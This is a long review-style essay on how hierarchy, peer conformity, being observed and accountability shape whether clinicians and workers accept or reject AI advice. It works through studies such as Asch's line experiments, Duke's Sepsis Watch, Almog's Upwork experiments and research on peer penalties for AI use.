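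The medical officer's explanation also differs from ordinary conformity. A junior who lacks the authority to decide isn't really the reviewer, even if the screen lists them as one. An audit might record that the junior rejected the antibiotic the AI recommended when someone else had made the decision at the morning round, and measures of acceptance would then attribute that decision to the wrong person.

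Seniors may also want juniors to consult them instead of the AI. In one study that Lambert and colleagues reviewed, senior physicians and nurses in neurosurgery said that junior colleagues should turn to them for guidance and final decisions. They feared that juniors would follow the system blindly. The table above gives that fear some support, but it also suggests that a senior's guidance could lead juniors to reject good AI advice.

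### Nurses with an algorithm's warning

The experiments with trainees measured whether subordinates spoke up to superiors who were following a script, so they could not measure whether superiors listened. In the simulated intensive care ward, the physicians were free to change their minds, but the nurse persuaded only two of them, both junior.

Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows the same problem in ordinary work. Every hour, its model estimates each patient's likelihood of developing sepsis within the next four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The emergency physicians decided on treatment, but the alerts went to rapid response nurses, who had to bring them to the physicians. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that experience with an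 earlier alert system had suggested that frontline staff, already tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more.

This arrangement put the nurses in an awkward position. They had not seen the patients they were calling about, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on the system, and some physicians complained that the tool interfered with their professional discretion. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a nurse named Sarro recalls physicians asking why the AI had flagged a patient. She had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. Citing the AI had spared her from claiming to know better than the physician, but unlike Hart, who could point to the patient's catheter, she had no argument when the physician disagreed.

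The nurses found ways around this. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call these efforts repair work, meaning the mending of relationships and routines that a new technology has disrupted. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules, asked physicians how they were doing to gauge their mood, and drew on their own clinical expertise. Whether a physician accepted a warning may therefore have depended partly on when the nurse called and how well the two knew each other. These accounts don't compare physicians who received the same alert with and without a nurse, so they can't show how much difference the nurses made.

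Nurses can also stop a warning from reaching the physician. In the hospital system described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the alerts and decided whether to pass them on. They passed on about 55%, and patients whose physicians were told were more likely to receive antibiotics on time. Telling the physician may not have caused this difference, because nurses may have passed on the clearest cases.

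The remaining 45% matter too. A nurse may hold back an alert because she has examined the patient and found the alert unconvincing, which saves the physician from a false alarm. She may also hold it back because the last physician she called was irritated. Both decisions look the same in the records, and neither counts as underreliance by the physician, who never saw the recommendation.

### Teaching people to object

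Airlines have tried to make objections less dependent on a subordinate's courage. Under the two-challenge rule, as KevinMD describes it, the pilot who is not flying asks whether the pilot at the controls is aware of the aircraft's position or attitude. If the flying pilot does not acknowledge the question, the other pilot challenges again, and takes over the controls if the second challenge also goes unacknowledged. Because a junior pilot who speaks up is following a set procedure, the challenge is less of a personal accusation.

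Anaesthesia training has adopted the approach. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reports that residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had only general teamwork training. The experiment varied the training and involved no AI.

Less specific preparation seems to do little. Violato's students had practised speaking up for patient safety in class about three weeks before the breathing tube simulation, but a third of them still failed to challenge the physician. The researchers also had some students write about how obedience leads to medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. A week later, those students were no more likely to object than students who had written about a neutral subject, such as a holiday.

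The cockpit rule would need changes before it could help with AI advice. It covers a pilot who fails to respond, but a senior doctor may well respond that she has seen the kidney result and agrees with the AI. The physician in Violato's simulation did much the same when he said the outcome was his responsibility. A nurse also can't take over a prescription the way a co-pilot can take over a plane. A hospital could instead require a second physician to review any AI-recommended dose that a colleague has challenged twice. Juniors could then take the dispute further without the senior having to give in to them.

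### Physicians who deny the influence

In two of the studies that Lambert and colleagues reviewed, physicians reported deciding whether to use decision-support systems independently of what supervisors and colleagues thought. They did say they were more willing to accept a system when patients were satisfied with it, but physicians can more comfortably admit to being influenced by patients than by supervisors or colleagues.

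The 2023 conformity study cites a survey that asked a different question, in which more than 85% of residents said they had felt pressure to go along with other people's ideas even when those ideas seemed wrong. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because a physician can choose freely to use an AI system and still give way when a consultant disputes one of its recommendations. Feeling pressure is also different from yielding to it.

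An experiment without AI shows why even honest answers can't settle the matter. In *Conformity of behaviors among medical students* (Beran, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012), 60 students inserted a needle into a model knee. For 36 of them, the knee had puncture marks in the wrong place, apparently left by other students. Of those 36, 31 (86%) put the needle in the wrong place, compared with 14 of the 24 (58%) who used an unmarked knee. Because the marks seemed to come from peers, the experiment tested conformity among people of equal rank.

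Afterwards, 24 of the 36 said that they had been unsure and drawn to the marks, or that following other students was customary. The other 12 said that they had considered the marks and then ignored them, or that the marks had not influenced them. Only five students chose the right place, so at least seven of those 12 chose a wrong one.

Those seven were not necessarily fooling themselves, since about seven of 12 would have gone wrong anyway at the error rate of students with an unmarked knee. Counting the 24 students who admitted following the marks and gave reasons for it would overstate the effect. Without marks, about 21 of the 36 would have chosen a wrong place, so the marks added roughly ten errors. Many of the 24 would probably have missed the right spot without them.

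People can report what they noticed and what they remember thinking, but they can't observe what they would have done otherwise. A physician who says a supervisor made no difference likewise can't observe what they would have done without the supervisor.

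## What colleagues are seen to do: majorities and norms

Most of the students who put a needle in the wrong place had little idea where it belonged, so copying others was a reasonable guess. Copying is harder to explain when people can see the right answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) studied that case by seating a male student among six to eight others and asking each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The student sat near the end of the row, so he heard almost everyone else answer first. Asch varied only what the other people said, and no machine gave advice.

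People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced the group gave its wrong answer in 36.8% of the rigged rounds. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time.

Participants erred 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Larger groups, of up to 15 people, had little further effect. If a reviewer treats an AI as another group member, one colleague who agrees with it might create a majority of two. But in Lu and colleagues' film review experiment, one peer who agreed with the AI didn't raise acceptance of its recommendations.

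In interviews afterwards, some participants who yielded most said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or thought that disagreeing showed some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Both informational and normative influence seem to have affected them. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is another reason to be cautious when physicians report that colleagues don't influence them.

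### One dissenter, or a private answer

When one other person in the room broke with the majority and gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Dissenters who were wrong also reduced errors. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose an even worse one, errors fell to 9%. When the dissenter's choice was less wrong than the majority's, errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate.

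In one version of the experiment, the truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, and participants then gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. Similarly, if a colleague objects to an AI recommendation and then accepts it, the reviewer might be no better able to resist it than if the colleague had never objected.

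Errors also fell when participants wrote their answers privately, to 12.5% according to Knowt's *Asch*, a set of student notes on Asch's later monograph. Student notes are a weak source for a number, but if it is correct, privacy removed about two-thirds of the errors. The partitions in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment removed only about a sixth, so it is unclear how much participants yielded because others would know their answers.

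### A modern replication, and harder tasks

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202. Five actors gave wrong answers on six of ten rounds, and participants went along with them 33% of the time. When participants earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. The experiment did not involve AI.

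Rewards for accuracy may increase conformity when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people heard two actors agree on a wrong answer before trying to identify a figure they had seen. A reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. In an online quiz with 391 people, payment also made participants more likely to pick the most popular answer. The 1996 experiment was small, but the pattern is plausible because people who want to be right have more reason to rely on others when they can't judge well for themselves. Organisations often use AI for difficult cases, so high stakes may make reviewers rely more on what their colleagues do.

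Franzen and Mader also asked participants five political questions that had no correct answer. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the actors had said yes than when they had said no. The researchers consider this remarkably close to their result for judging lines. But the 38 points are the difference between two groups that the actors influenced in opposite directions, so the effect in either direction may have been only about half as large.

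### Three colleagues and one AI output

Colleagues who accept an AI recommendation could influence a reviewer in both ways seen in Asch's interviews. Their acceptance looks like extra evidence that the recommendation is right, and it makes her stand out if she rejects it. But if they only repeated the AI's recommendation, their agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose a doctor reads a chest X-ray as normal and an AI flags it as abnormal. Doctors are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, on normal and abnormal X-rays alike. Their mistakes are unrelated, and half of all X-rays are abnormal, so the odds of an abnormality start at 1 to 1. The AI's flag multiplies those odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the doctor's reading multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4. The resulting odds are 3 to 4, a 43% chance of an abnormality, so the doctor is still slightly more likely to be right than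 the AI.

She then learns that three colleagues have also called the X-ray abnormal. How much this should change her mind depends on how they reached that answer.

| How each colleague decided | Effect of each on the odds | Chance of an abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Read the X-ray without seeing the AI's flag | × 4 | 98% |
| Copied the AI | × 1 | 43% |
| Copied the AI four times in five, otherwise relied on their own reading | × 1.14 | 53% |

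Three colleagues who always copy the AI will say "abnormal" whenever it does, whatever the X-ray shows, so their agreement leaves the chance of an abnormality at 43%. A doctor who mistakes them for independent readers will think the chance is 98%.

Disagreement is much more informative than agreement. In the last row of the table, a colleague who says "normal" can't have copied the AI, so that answer counts as a full independent reading and divides the odds by four. If two of the three colleagues agree with the AI and one disagrees, the chance of an abnormality is 20%. Offsetting one such disagreement would take more than ten agreements.

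In Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the majority was also repeating a single source. The first actor read the answers from a small card, and the others followed his lead. Many participants yielded even though they suspected that the others were blindly following the first speaker. Warning the doctor that her colleagues may have copied the AI might therefore not be enough. A hospital could instead have colleagues record their own readings before the flag appears, so that any agreement would be independent of the AI.

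### Following an AI's obvious mistakes

AI advice can draw people away from an obvious answer even when no colleague is present. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies in which 1,445 crowd workers classified simple images. People could do the tasks perfectly without help, yet many followed an AI's plainly wrong recommendations. An earlier version of the work, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), reported that participants in three studies with 1,085 workers followed the wrong advice on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Participants were less likely to follow identical recommendations from humans. The studies varied the advice and its source but did not add a third party.

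Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of this to normative pressure. They argue that algorithms have a recognised standing at work, which makes contradicting them uncomfortable. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partially mediated overreliance, meaning that it statistically accounted for part of the effect.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The workers could do the task alone, which seems to rule out a need for information, but Asch's participants could also judge the lines almost perfectly, and some still concluded that they were wrong. The discomfort is also ambiguous. A worker may feel uneasy because whoever pays for the task might disapprove, or because disagreeing with the AI suggests a mistake. The researchers also measured discomfort instead of assigning it at random, so something else, such as low self-confidence, could have caused both it and the conformity.

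AI advice influenced workers more than human advice did, but this doesn't show whether they followed it because they trusted the AI or because they were concerned about approval. Although a machine can't disapprove of anyone, workers may assume that the employer who supplied it would disapprove if they ignored it. Workers also conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life, perhaps because they felt freer to disagree or because they looked at the images more carefully. Researchers could test this directly by telling a randomly chosen group of workers that nobody could see whether they had followed the AI. If those workers conformed less than the others, concern about approval would be a better explanation than trust in the AI.

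Liel and Zalmanson (2020), in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, found that wrong advice with an AI label was persuasive even compared with advice that supposedly came from a crowd. But a crowd of strangers described on a screen is very different from people in the same conversation. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested 165 people on moral dilemmas. Some answered without any outside influence, and the rest heard either six actors on a video call or a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. On a score where lower numbers are supposed to mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave only answers.

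One AI that gave reasons appeared to have about as much influence as six people who gave none, but the comparison is difficult to interpret. The score measures distance from answers derived from the control group, whose typical choices the actors and the AI were meant to contradict, so being close to those answers would normally suggest independence. The experiment also never had people and an AI give advice together.

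### Norms about using AI

A reviewer may also notice what colleagues usually do, even if those colleagues have no opinion on the case at hand. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee sees that colleagues, or a superior, usually ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. The employee then uses one of the two, and in every version the client complains about the resulting report. The researchers varied which source was the norm, whose behaviour set that norm, and which source the employee used. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale.

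The table combines the results for colleagues and superiors.

| What others usually did | Regret after using the AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Used the AI | 3.90 | 3.25 |

In this scenario, using the AI led to more regret than asking the analyst, whatever the norm was. The gap was smaller when others used the AI too, mainly because using it then led to less regret. Refusing the AI when everyone else used it caused hardly any extra regret, perhaps because the alternative was an experienced human, and few people would blame a newcomer for consulting one.

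Kornowicz and colleagues found no significant difference between norms set by colleagues and norms set by a superior. Regret was 0.16 points higher when the employee had observed a superior, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.36. That comparison includes employees who followed the norm. A more relevant measure is how much regret rose when the employee broke the norm, which was about 0.2 points for both sources, based on the group averages. However, the superior in the story only set an example. A senior with the final say, as in the Singapore interviews about antibiotics, could matter more.

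The experiment gives only indirect evidence about acceptance. Participants didn't choose whether to use the AI and never saw any advice. They reported regret after the failure, but regret can affect a reviewer's decision only if she anticipates it. Kornowicz and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2018 study by Alexander and colleagues, in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

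### Panels of AIs

Disagreement among advisers also matters when all the advisers are AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan, who each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. In the first of two studies, participants answered once, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases. The study varied the number of AI advisers but included no other people.

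The table shows how participants with three AIs responded when they had first disagreed with the majority of the panel.

| Task | Overreliance, unanimous panel | Overreliance, one dissenting AI | Underreliance, unanimous panel | Underreliance, one dissenting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

A dissenting AI went with much less overreliance but more underreliance in all three tasks.

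Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomize whether the AIs agreed. The AIs probably split on harder cases, and the unanimous predictions of five AIs were highly accurate, so following them was usually sensible. Some of the difference in the table may therefore be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the dissent.

When one of five AIs dissented, people switched to the majority's answer less often in two tasks, with rates falling from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. The drop for income, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. One dissenter did not significantly change overreliance in any task, and average overreliance rose for reoffending. When the panel split three to two, seeing the advice no longer improved accuracy. In two of the three tasks, three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one, but five did not do significantly better than one in any task.

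The panel members were machines, so these results apply to human majorities only by analogy. Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not significantly change how much participants relied on them. A face on a screen apparently doesn't create the concern about approval that a real colleague can. The AIs were also separate models that sometimes disagreed, so their agreement provided some evidence that they were right, unlike agreement among three colleagues who all repeat one AI's output.

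### Adopting a tool and accepting its advice

Doctors have described similar influences at work. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* reports interviews with 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic. One mentioned a "herd effect" and said she might avoid the tool if many others weren't using it. Another said he would want to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. A third objected that a widely used tool isn't necessarily correct, and said she would be the one who had to call a patient back after a mistake. The study did not vary the AI's output or what colleagues did.

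The first two doctors were talking about adopting a tool, which is a different decision from accepting one of its recommendations. At this clinic, doctors could discharge a patient without waiting for a radiologist if both they and the AI considered the X-ray normal. Some doctors who had adopted the tool and valued this option still waited for the radiologist when the AI flagged an abnormality, because they thought it raised too many false alarms. Earlier testing supports their caution, since about 23% of the tool's abnormal flags were wrong.

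Surveys often use "acceptance" to mean adoption. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi (2026) refer to the "AI acceptance" of the 119 health workers and students they surveyed, but they analysed intention to adopt AI. Intention rose by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of social influence, and the abstract doesn't say whether this was statistically significant. Because the survey didn't vary any advice or ask respondents to judge a recommendation, it can't show whether a stronger intention to adopt AI would lead people to accept more right advice, more wrong advice or both.

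Colleagues' behaviour is better evidence about whether to adopt an AI tool than about whether to accept a particular recommendation. If three doctors have each used a tool on 100 different patients and learned how those patients fared, they know a good deal about its accuracy, and following them in adopting it is sensible. If the same doctors merely repeat its output on a single X-ray, they add no evidence about that patient beyond the output itself.

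Even colleagues' experience can mislead if they pass on only part of it. One doctor at the Singapore clinic had heard how the tool spotted a collapsed lung and the patient received care. Colleagues may be less likely to talk about false alarms, and they can't describe errors that nobody has noticed.

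## Being observed while using AI advice

An observer learns what a reviewer did with the AI's advice, which colleagues who set an example may never learn. This can affect the reviewer in two ways. Image concern may lead her to accept less advice than she privately thinks she should. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify her decision, may lead her to check the advice more carefully, and so change which advice she accepts rather than how much. A senior doctor watching her could cause both effects at once, so an experiment has to hold one constant to measure the other.

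### An evaluator who can see the switches

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) came close to isolating image concern. Almog hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images each into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. After categorising each image, the worker saw an AI's answer and, if the two differed, could keep the first answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and sometimes got images wrong that look easy to people.

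The job paid $10. Workers also knew that 30% of them would be invited to repeat it for $20, and that a human resources specialist's evaluation would guide the choice. Almog randomly assigned them to three groups of about 150.

- In the private group, workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy.
- In the public group, they knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.
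- The third group had the same conditions as the public group, plus a message that Almog had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record on Upwork.

Workers in all three groups knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task, so everyone was accountable for accuracy. The groups received the same AI advice but differed in what the observer knew.

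Workers in the private group switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% in the other two groups combined. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the other two, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. The observed workers gave up accuracy, which the specialist was looking for, to reduce how often they switched to the AI's answer, which should not have mattered.

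Observed workers were no better at choosing when to switch answers. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. In the private group, the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55.3% to 79.1%. Workers gained 23.8 points by switching on 30.5% of images, or about 0.78 extra correct answers per switch. The observed groups gained 20.3 points by switching on 26.2% of images, which is almost the same rate. If they had dropped only the switches they needed least, their remaining switches would have added more correct answers on average. Almog reached the same conclusion with a simulation in which randomly cancelling 14% of the private group's switches cut its gain to 20.4 points, close to the observed groups' gain.

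Switches were right at the same rate in both groups, so the observed workers must have followed fewer wrong recommendations (less overreliance) as well as fewer right ones (more underreliance). Underreliance mattered more here because the AI was more accurate than any worker alone, and always accepting its advice would have given a score of about 85%. With a much less accurate AI, the same reluctance could have improved the results.

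The specialist saw how often workers changed their answers, and this may have embarrassed workers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as looking indecisive or revealing how many of their first answers were wrong. No group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI. Reliance is harder to spot in workplaces where the recommendation appears before workers give their own answer, and Almog notes that it could take days or months to identify the heaviest users there.

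### What the workers feared

After the task, Almog told workers that they would receive public feedback on their Upwork profiles and let them choose one sentence for it, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Observed workers also learned that the feedback would state whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the observed groups, although effort was the most popular choice in both. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence as the least important of the three to show employers in general, but the most important in work with AI.

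The instructions may have encouraged this answer, because they reminded observed workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers. But the workers did seem to dislike the idea of disclosure. When Almog asked whether the feedback should include the comparison of AI use, about 30% said no, and Almog left it out for everyone.

Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points among observed workers who were shown the message about their strong records and by 4.0 among those who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almog had expected the message to ease workers' concern. Workers spent longer on the screen with the extra message, so they had probably read it. Some said afterwards that it had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used less AI to try to meet them.

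The workers' fear matched how they judged one another. Almog rehired some of the observed workers and asked 93 of them to score 20 real profiles, each showing a worker's accuracy and AI use. A higher score made the evaluator more likely to be paired with that worker, and evaluators earned money for each correct answer their partner gave. On average, a profile gained one point for each percentage point of accuracy and lost 0.36 for each percentage point of AI use, so a worker who was ten points less accurate could get the same score by using AI about 28 percentage points less. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant response to AI use, 69 gave lower scores to workers who used it more. However, all 93 had done the first job under observation, which may have taught them to treat AI use as something evaluators care about.

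Almog's model of the decision gives a sense of how large this penalty is. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever she is less sure of her first answer than she is of the AI's. If she expects observers to mark down switching, her cut-off becomes

cut-off = AI accuracy − penalty per switch

where the penalty is measured in correct answers. With an AI that is right 85% of the time and the penalty of 0.36 that workers applied to each other, the cut-off is 0.49. A worker who is 70% sure of her answer would keep it, because switching would gain her 0.15 of a correct answer but cost her the equivalent of 0.36.

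Under this rule, workers would give up a switch only if it was worth less than 0.36 of a correct answer. The observed workers lost about 0.8 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up, since their gain from the AI fell by 3.5 points while their switching fell by 4.3. They may have feared a much larger penalty than the one they later imposed. But they also gave up valuable switches as readily as less valuable ones, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart.

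### Only embarrassment at stake

The Upwork workers risked losing a better-paid job. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed that risk in an experiment with 220 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants. They did the same task and earned a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone then joined a one- to two-minute video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The experiment did not vary the AI's advice.

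| | Upwork, private | Upwork, observed | Video call, bonus only | Video call, AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched after first disagreeing | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy fell by 2.7 points in both experiments, and each switch again added about 0.78 correct answers, whether or not anyone reviewed it. Embarrassment alone seems enough to produce the effect. We can't conclude that the prospect of a job adds nothing, because the observers also differed. The Upwork specialist read anonymous figures, while the Prolific participants had to face someone on a call. In the group whose AI use was subject to review, 42 of 110 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of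 110 in the other group.

In the video call experiment, switching fell considerably among participants from ethnic minorities but did not change among white participants. Almog warned that people's concerns about how others see them could worsen inequality at work. The larger Upwork experiment found no such difference between groups, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

Almog expects stronger effects in ordinary workplaces, where people care more about what observers think. That is plausible, but colleagues have other evidence of a person's ability, so they learn less from seeing that person accept one recommendation. The message about workers' records was meant to imitate this familiarity, but a sentence in the instructions is a poor substitute for years of working together.

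### How observers judge people who use AI

Clinicians think less of a colleague who relies on AI, according to *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, read about a physician choosing a diabetes drug. The physician made the same recommendation in every version but used either no AI, generative AI as the main decision-making tool, or generative AI only to verify the decision.

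| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Describing the AI as a check restored a little over half of the lost rating for skill. Almog's workers used the AI in a similar way, since they always answered first, but they still switched answers less often when somebody could see them do it. The clinicians marked the physician down for using generative AI even though they rated it slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7).

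The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also had little information about the physician beyond a short description. A real colleague who had watched the physician work for years might react less strongly.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. In four experiments with 4,439 people, those who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, observers judged AI users more harshly than people who got help from a colleague or from other software. This suggests that Almog's workers had reason to worry about relying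 on AI in particular, as well as about changing their answers.

The penalty for using AI depends on who is judging. In a hiring task in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), people who did not use AI hired AI users less often. But familiarity with AI doesn't always remove the penalty. Almog's evaluators had used AI in the same job they were judging and still marked others down for using it.

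How harshly people judge someone for using AI also depends on the task and the person. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise AI use much less in practical tasks, such as writing code, than in social tasks that are supposed to show care. A doctor's work involves both, so a patient or colleague might object more to AI that helps with a conversation than to AI that calculates a dose.

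These penalties may shrink as more people use AI. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once everybody uses AI, observers will learn less from whether someone uses it and pay more attention to the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues surveyed clinicians in 2024, so attitudes may already have changed. If a hospital shows an AI's recommendation to every doctor, using the system no longer sets anyone apart, though how often each doctor accepts its advice still could.

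### Patients as observers

Patients and their families also watch doctors use AI. Patients' satisfaction mattered to some of the physicians in Lambert and colleagues' review, but that finding doesn't show whether a doctor is more likely to accept a recommendation when the patient is in the room. Yang and colleagues studied only clinicians and recommend studying how patients react to doctors who use AI, because those reactions could affect trust and whether patients follow treatment.

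If a patient's presence affects whether a doctor accepts AI advice, the direction of the effect probably depends on what the patient can see. A patient who sees the doctor consult an AI system may think she is unsure, but usually can't tell whether she accepts its advice. A doctor worried about her image could read the recommendation outside the room and then follow it. If the patient can also read the recommendation, the patient can tell when the doctor rejects it, and she may have to explain why she thinks it is wrong. She might then accept advice she doubts to avoid an awkward conversation.

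### Having to answer for the decision

People who doubt an automated aid don't always check it. Students in Skitka's simulated flying task estimated that their aid gave correct instructions only about 82% of the time, when the true rate was 94%, yet they often followed it even when their own instruments contradicted it. Accountability might give people a stronger reason to check.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether holding professional pilots accountable affected their performance in simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors. It made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

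The second result came from a post hoc analysis, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, or pilots who had checked may have described themselves as accountable afterwards. The pilots' self-reports are also somewhat doubtful, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember cues that had not been there. The manipulation may have failed because professional pilots already expect to answer for how they fly, and a researcher's instructions add little to that.

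Other experiments have had more success. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In the first, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountable people made fewer omission and commission errors. This fits the idea that accountability prompts people to watch the instruments and check the aid against them. Greater reluctance to follow the aid can't explain the result on its own, because it would reduce commission errors but wouldn't help people notice problems the aid had failed to announce.

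*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of automated advice. Only some students were held accountable, and the advice was 60% reliable for some and 80% reliable for others. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable. This is consistent with accountable students checking the advice, since checking matters most when an aid is often wrong.

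Wilkins also tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. In an experiment, 40 people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and had different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. The pilots showed the reverse pattern, in that their behavior varied with how accountable they felt but not with what the researchers had told them. The groups in the game also differed in whether they thought anyone was recording their choices, so the expected interview may not have caused the differences in sharing and scores. The game required cooperation, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation.

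Accountability can improve checking only if people have something to check the advice against. A pilot can compare an automated instruction with the instruments, and a doctor can look at the chart, but Almog's workers could only look again at a blurred image. They spent extra time on it, but their first answers were no more accurate. When several people monitor the same system, giving each person feedback on their own performance may help keep them all checking.

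### When the reviewer knows what the observer thinks

Accountability has mixed effects even when no machine is involved. In a 1999 review that Wilkins summarises, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock found that it helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to justify themselves, and when they did not know their audience's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people also need to respect their audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

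People who know an observer's opinion can easily prepare by agreeing with it. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people expected to justify their political views to someone else. Those who knew that the other person was liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, but did not think about the issues in a more complex way. Those who did not know kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways, apparently to anticipate objections. The experiment varied what people knew about the observer and did not involve AI advice.

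Suppose a junior doctor will have to explain to a consultant why she accepted or rejected a dose recommended by the hospital's AI system. If she knows whether the consultant likes or distrusts the system, her safe choice is to match that view, whether or not the dose is right, so she has little reason to check the patient's chart. If she doesn't know the consultant's view, she has to prepare for objections to either choice, and the best way to do that is to find out whether the dose suits the patient.

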